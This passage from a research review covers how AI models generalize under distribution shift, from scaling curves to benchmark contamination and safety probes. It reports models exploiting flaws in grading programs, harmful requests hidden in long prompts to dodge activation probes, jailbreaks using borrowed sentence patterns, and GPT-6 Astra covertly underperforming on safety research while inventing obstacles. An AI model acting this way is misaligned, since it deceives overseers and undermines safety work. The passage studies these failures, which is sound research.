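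The team's predictions also failed for inoculation prompting. Models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the program that grades their work. To keep this habit from spreading, developers can ask for it in training and forbid it in use, so that the model links the habit to the request. This worked in the team's test. The researchers expected it to work less well if the training prompt mentioned that later prompts would forbid the habit, but this made no difference. When they expressed the request as a switch set to 0 or 1, the technique stopped working entirely until they reworded the test prompt. The team's best guess is that no short theory can explain when transfer happens.

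Some narrower predictions have succeeded. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicts that a behavior learned under one persona will spread further if that persona resembles the model's default. To test this, the researchers trained a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a persona's prompt as it would by default. They then taught it a behavior under the same prompt. The behavior became less confined to the persona in all nine conditions. When the behavior was exploiting flaws in grading and the persona was one called Competitor, the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. In toy models, de la Fuente and Conmy found that training on the reason for a behavior can make it generalize better than training on examples alone. Developers can use findings like these to make a behavior spread more or less widely, but they still have to test where it spreads.

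Even complete knowledge of the training data may not be enough to predict how a model will generalize. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to act like a particular US president when the prompt contained a number that hid that president's position in the sequence, and they left some presidents out of the training data. With some random seeds, the model learned the pattern and its accuracy on the omitted presidents rose from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, but with other seeds it never did. The training loss didn't change abruptly when accuracy rose, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

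## Measurements on large models facing unfamiliar inputs

The controlled experiments mostly used small models or artificial fine-tuning data. The evidence on large models in use is mainly test scores. In these scores, performance on one distribution often predicts performance on another far more precisely than one would expect from the theorems about distribution shift.

### Accuracy on the line

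Researchers first studied such a pattern closely in image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line when both accuracies were on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). If a shift lowered every model's probit score by 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to 78%, and one with 97.5% to 93%.

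For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on a newly collected version explained 99.6% of the variation in the latter. A similar line explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. In the cases the researchers checked, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. A typical theorem allows much more variation. If two distributions differ by 0.2 in total variation distance, a model with 90% accuracy on one could have between 70% and 100% on the other.

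Some shifts did not fit this pattern. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models that were about 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored between 50% (the same as guessing) and 95% on the new one. For photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

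Average accuracy over a whole dataset can also hide opposite trends within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole dataset but −0.60 over a subset with 77% of the images. Both can be true because large gains on a few inputs can outweigh small losses on many. For example, if a model with higher ordinary accuracy gains 10 points on 30% of the shifted inputs and loses 2 points on the rest, its average still rises by 1.6 points.

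The subsets kept their negative correlations on models that weren't used to select them, while random subsets had positive correlations. Since the researchers were looking for bad subsets, we can't tell how often a real user's inputs would resemble one. But the models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain lung-lining conditions, and a specialist clinic might see many such patients. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the overall correlation negative.

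Other methods try to predict a model's performance on shifted data. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods fail on datasets where a misleading clue is strongly linked to the right answer, even though such clues are one of the main reasons to want a warning that a model will perform poorly. The methods did much better when the researchers tested each category of image separately, which removed the link.

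### Loss-to-loss scaling

For language models, researchers have found similar curves relating a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They fitted the formula

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on two datasets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are estimates of the lowest losses that models with the same training data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. For test questions, the loss is the log loss on the correct answer.

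The training data had by far the largest effect on the curve. Model size, optimizer settings and context length had almost no effect, and even replacing a transformer such as Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, had little. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters, trained either on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, or on C4, a collection of general web text. The validation loss is averaged over five collections of text, and the test loss over five sets of questions, including MMLU.

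| Training data | Architecture | Validation loss | Test loss | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models had the same validation loss, but their test losses differed by 0.74. More than four fifths of that difference came from MMLU. On two of the other tests, the model trained on C4 did slightly better, so neither dataset was better on every test.

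Some models from another group, however, did not fall on the curves, possibly because they used the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them. The formula also fitted less well early in training. The tests used ordinary English questions, so their results don't contradict the experiments by Mészáros and colleagues, in which transformers and LSTMs with similar losses handled impossible prompts very differently.

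A low loss on the correct answer doesn't ensure that the model chooses it. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% and the probability of a wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%. The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, but the model's top choice changes from right to wrong. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, although its loss followed the curve well.

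Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 showed predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance fluctuated, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets appeared better. Two groups trained models on the same collection of text, but performance on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in the other's.

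Forecasts have improved since then. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate a model's results instead of fitting a fixed formula. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it worked for model families absent from its training data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the finding that models with the same training data and loss have similar abilities, but they warn that extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors. Their small models followed a clear trend only after extensive tuning. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 training configurations per model size, and needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

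Most developers of frontier models don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to draw such curves, but the models' scores on different tests are still correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79 between scores on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic questions to simulated office work. A single factor accounted for most of what the scores had in common, and about half of the variation in that factor tracked the models' release dates. Newer models tend to score higher across the benchmarks, so a high score on one is good evidence of a high score on another, though the correlation doesn't show that the same skill produces both.

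### Why a good fit isn't a guarantee

To fit a line for a new distribution, a developer needs labeled examples from it and results for many earlier models. But if those examples are a random sample of deployment inputs, testing the new model on them already gives a guarantee, by Hoeffding's inequality. A fitted line is most useful for planning, when the new model doesn't exist yet or is expensive to test.

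Turning the forecast into a guarantee requires an assumption about how the new model relates to the earlier ones. Suppose a developer fits a line to some models and finds that it predicts the accuracy of 99 others to within 3 points. If the next model is exchangeable with those 99, the chance that the line misses by more than 3 points is at most 1%, by the same argument as in conformal prediction. But a new flagship model isn't exchangeable with earlier models, because it is usually the most capable so far and its developers have often changed the data and the training methods.

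Even a perfect linear fit would predict only accuracy averaged over many inputs. A serious failure on one input in a million lowers accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, far too little to notice in the scatter around any of these lines.

### How much of the test was in the training data

A model may do well on a supposedly unfamiliar test because its training data contained something very similar. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models that match images with captions or generate images from text. It compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets with the performance of 34 models.

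Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency. For example, if accuracy were 40% for concepts with 100 training examples and every tenfold increase added 10 points, reaching 80% would take a million examples. This is a serious limit because most concepts are rare. The researchers also removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its overall performance changed drastically, but it still did better on more frequent concepts, so near-copies of the test images can't fully explain this trend.

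Combinations of concepts can be rare even if each concept is common. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that image models were more accurate on pairs of concepts that appeared together in the training captions more often than chance would predict. The 4,029 concepts in the study form about 8 million pairs, so no dataset is likely to have many examples of each pair.

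For language models, the connection with word frequency is less clear. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.4 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens from different sources. On a set of easy science questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 74%, the one trained on DCLM 70%, and the one trained on C4 61%. Nearly every word in the questions appeared in all three datasets, but FineWeb-Edu matched the questions' word frequencies best, with a cross-entropy of 11.2 bits per word, compared with 11.5 for DCLM and 11.6 for C4. DCLM and C4 differed by only 0.1 bits, yet accuracy fell more between them (9 points) than between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM (4 points). The datasets also differ in quality, so word frequency is probably only part of the reason for the differences in accuracy.

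Training data can also contain whole test problems in different wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test problem. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, and found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a test based on CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for matching strings of text, but no standard filter caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

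The researchers then measured how much such duplicates raise scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% both on those questions and on the other half. It didn't rise on a related test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was narrow. Fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP problems raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, while rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped.

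In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each duplicated question, about the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. On the questions without duplicates, all three models tested were 10 to 11 points more accurate than versions trained without this contamination. This probably overstates the usual effect, because duplicating 125 questions at once made 5% of the training examples resemble the test. For one model, part of the difference also came from the uncontaminated version getting worse during training.

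Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that none of this matters to users if developers can bring all common tasks into the training distribution. The objection is reasonable, because a model trained on thousands of similar requests is more useful than one that wasn't, and broad data make it less likely that a request is new in any important way. But a high score then partly measures how well the training data cover the test. It is weak evidence of how the model performs on requests the data don't cover, and outsiders can't identify those requests without access to the data.

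### New problems with checkable answers

Tests built from new material reduce this overlap. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its environments, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

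This is strong evidence that recent models can handle some kinds of novelty that earlier models could not. A forecast based on the March scores would have been far too pessimistic. However, the score depends on the setup, and developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar puzzles.

Open mathematical problems are a stricter test, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof that month of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December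 2026) how an Anthropic model settled that problem the same month. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The model constructed a transformation that doesn't.

Proof-checking programs accepted formal versions of both proofs. These programs test every step against fixed logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or whether the model is usually right. A sound checker would reject any proof of a false theorem, even from a model that was trying to deceive people. People have to trust only the checker and the translation of the problem into formal language.

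The model therefore doesn't need to be reliable. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and the checker rejects the failures. This is best-of-$N$ sampling with an almost perfect checker, where good coverage is enough. We can be certain of the finished proof, but not of the model's next answer. We also can't calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems unless we know how many problems the model failed to solve.

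Most requests have no comparable checker. A program can verify that code passes its tests, but the code may still have a security flaw that the tests don't cover. For medical advice or a hiring decision, the right answer may become clear only much later, if at all.

### Safety monitors on longer inputs

Distribution shift also causes failures in the systems developers use to monitor their models. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for example to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed this activity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on long ones.

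A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request simply because the prompt is long. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, so the probe catches the request. If a user hides the same 50 tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average is about −0.98, so the probe misses it.

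Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of an average over the whole input. These did better on long inputs without being trained on any. Training on long inputs would have been more than ten times as expensive. Combining a probe with Gemini itself worked better still. The system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini.

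Google has deployed probes informed by this work. But according to the paper, multi-turn conversations and jailbreak attempts remain partly unsolved problems, and the new methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The fix for long inputs worked because the researchers knew which change to prepare for.

### Sentence patterns as misleading clues

A shift can also break a connection that a model learned between two features of its training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using different sentence patterns for different subjects. The largest, a 13-billion-parameter model, answered correctly 94% of the time when a fact appeared in its usual pattern and 40% when it appeared in another subject's pattern. In the usual pattern, it still gave the trained answer 93% of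 the time after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites.

In one example from the paper, a model answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" But when the researchers filled the usual patterns with random words, the three fine-tuned models gave the trained answer only 13% to 24% of the time.

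The researchers also tested for the effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at classifying messages as positive or negative fell from 85% to 48% when reworded instructions followed a sentence pattern from another task. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, showed no drop on the same comparison but large drops on some others. Some harmful requests also got past the safeguards of OLMo-2 and a version of GPT-4o when they used sentence patterns from unrelated subjects.

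Both studies tested changes that the researchers chose. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but we can't infer from the number of failures how often deployment inputs will cause one. The encouraging results have the same problem, since researchers tend to measure accuracy on shifts where correct answers are easy to obtain.

### A gap that appeared in post-training

Sometimes the stated purpose of a task changes. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research to make models more capable and about 10% when it was framed as safety research.

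The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The hidden drop is more troubling, because a researcher who receives poor work without an explanation may conclude that the idea doesn't work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The loss-to-loss curves describe pretraining, so they couldn't have predicted this growth. Later training can change behavior that seems unrelated to what is being trained, as emergent misalignment shows, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently in them. Measurements of a base model or an earlier assistant can therefore miss a change in the version people use. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no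 gap between the two kinds of work. A developer who relied on that result and on GPT-6 Astra's score for capabilities research would have forecast about 16% for safety research as well.
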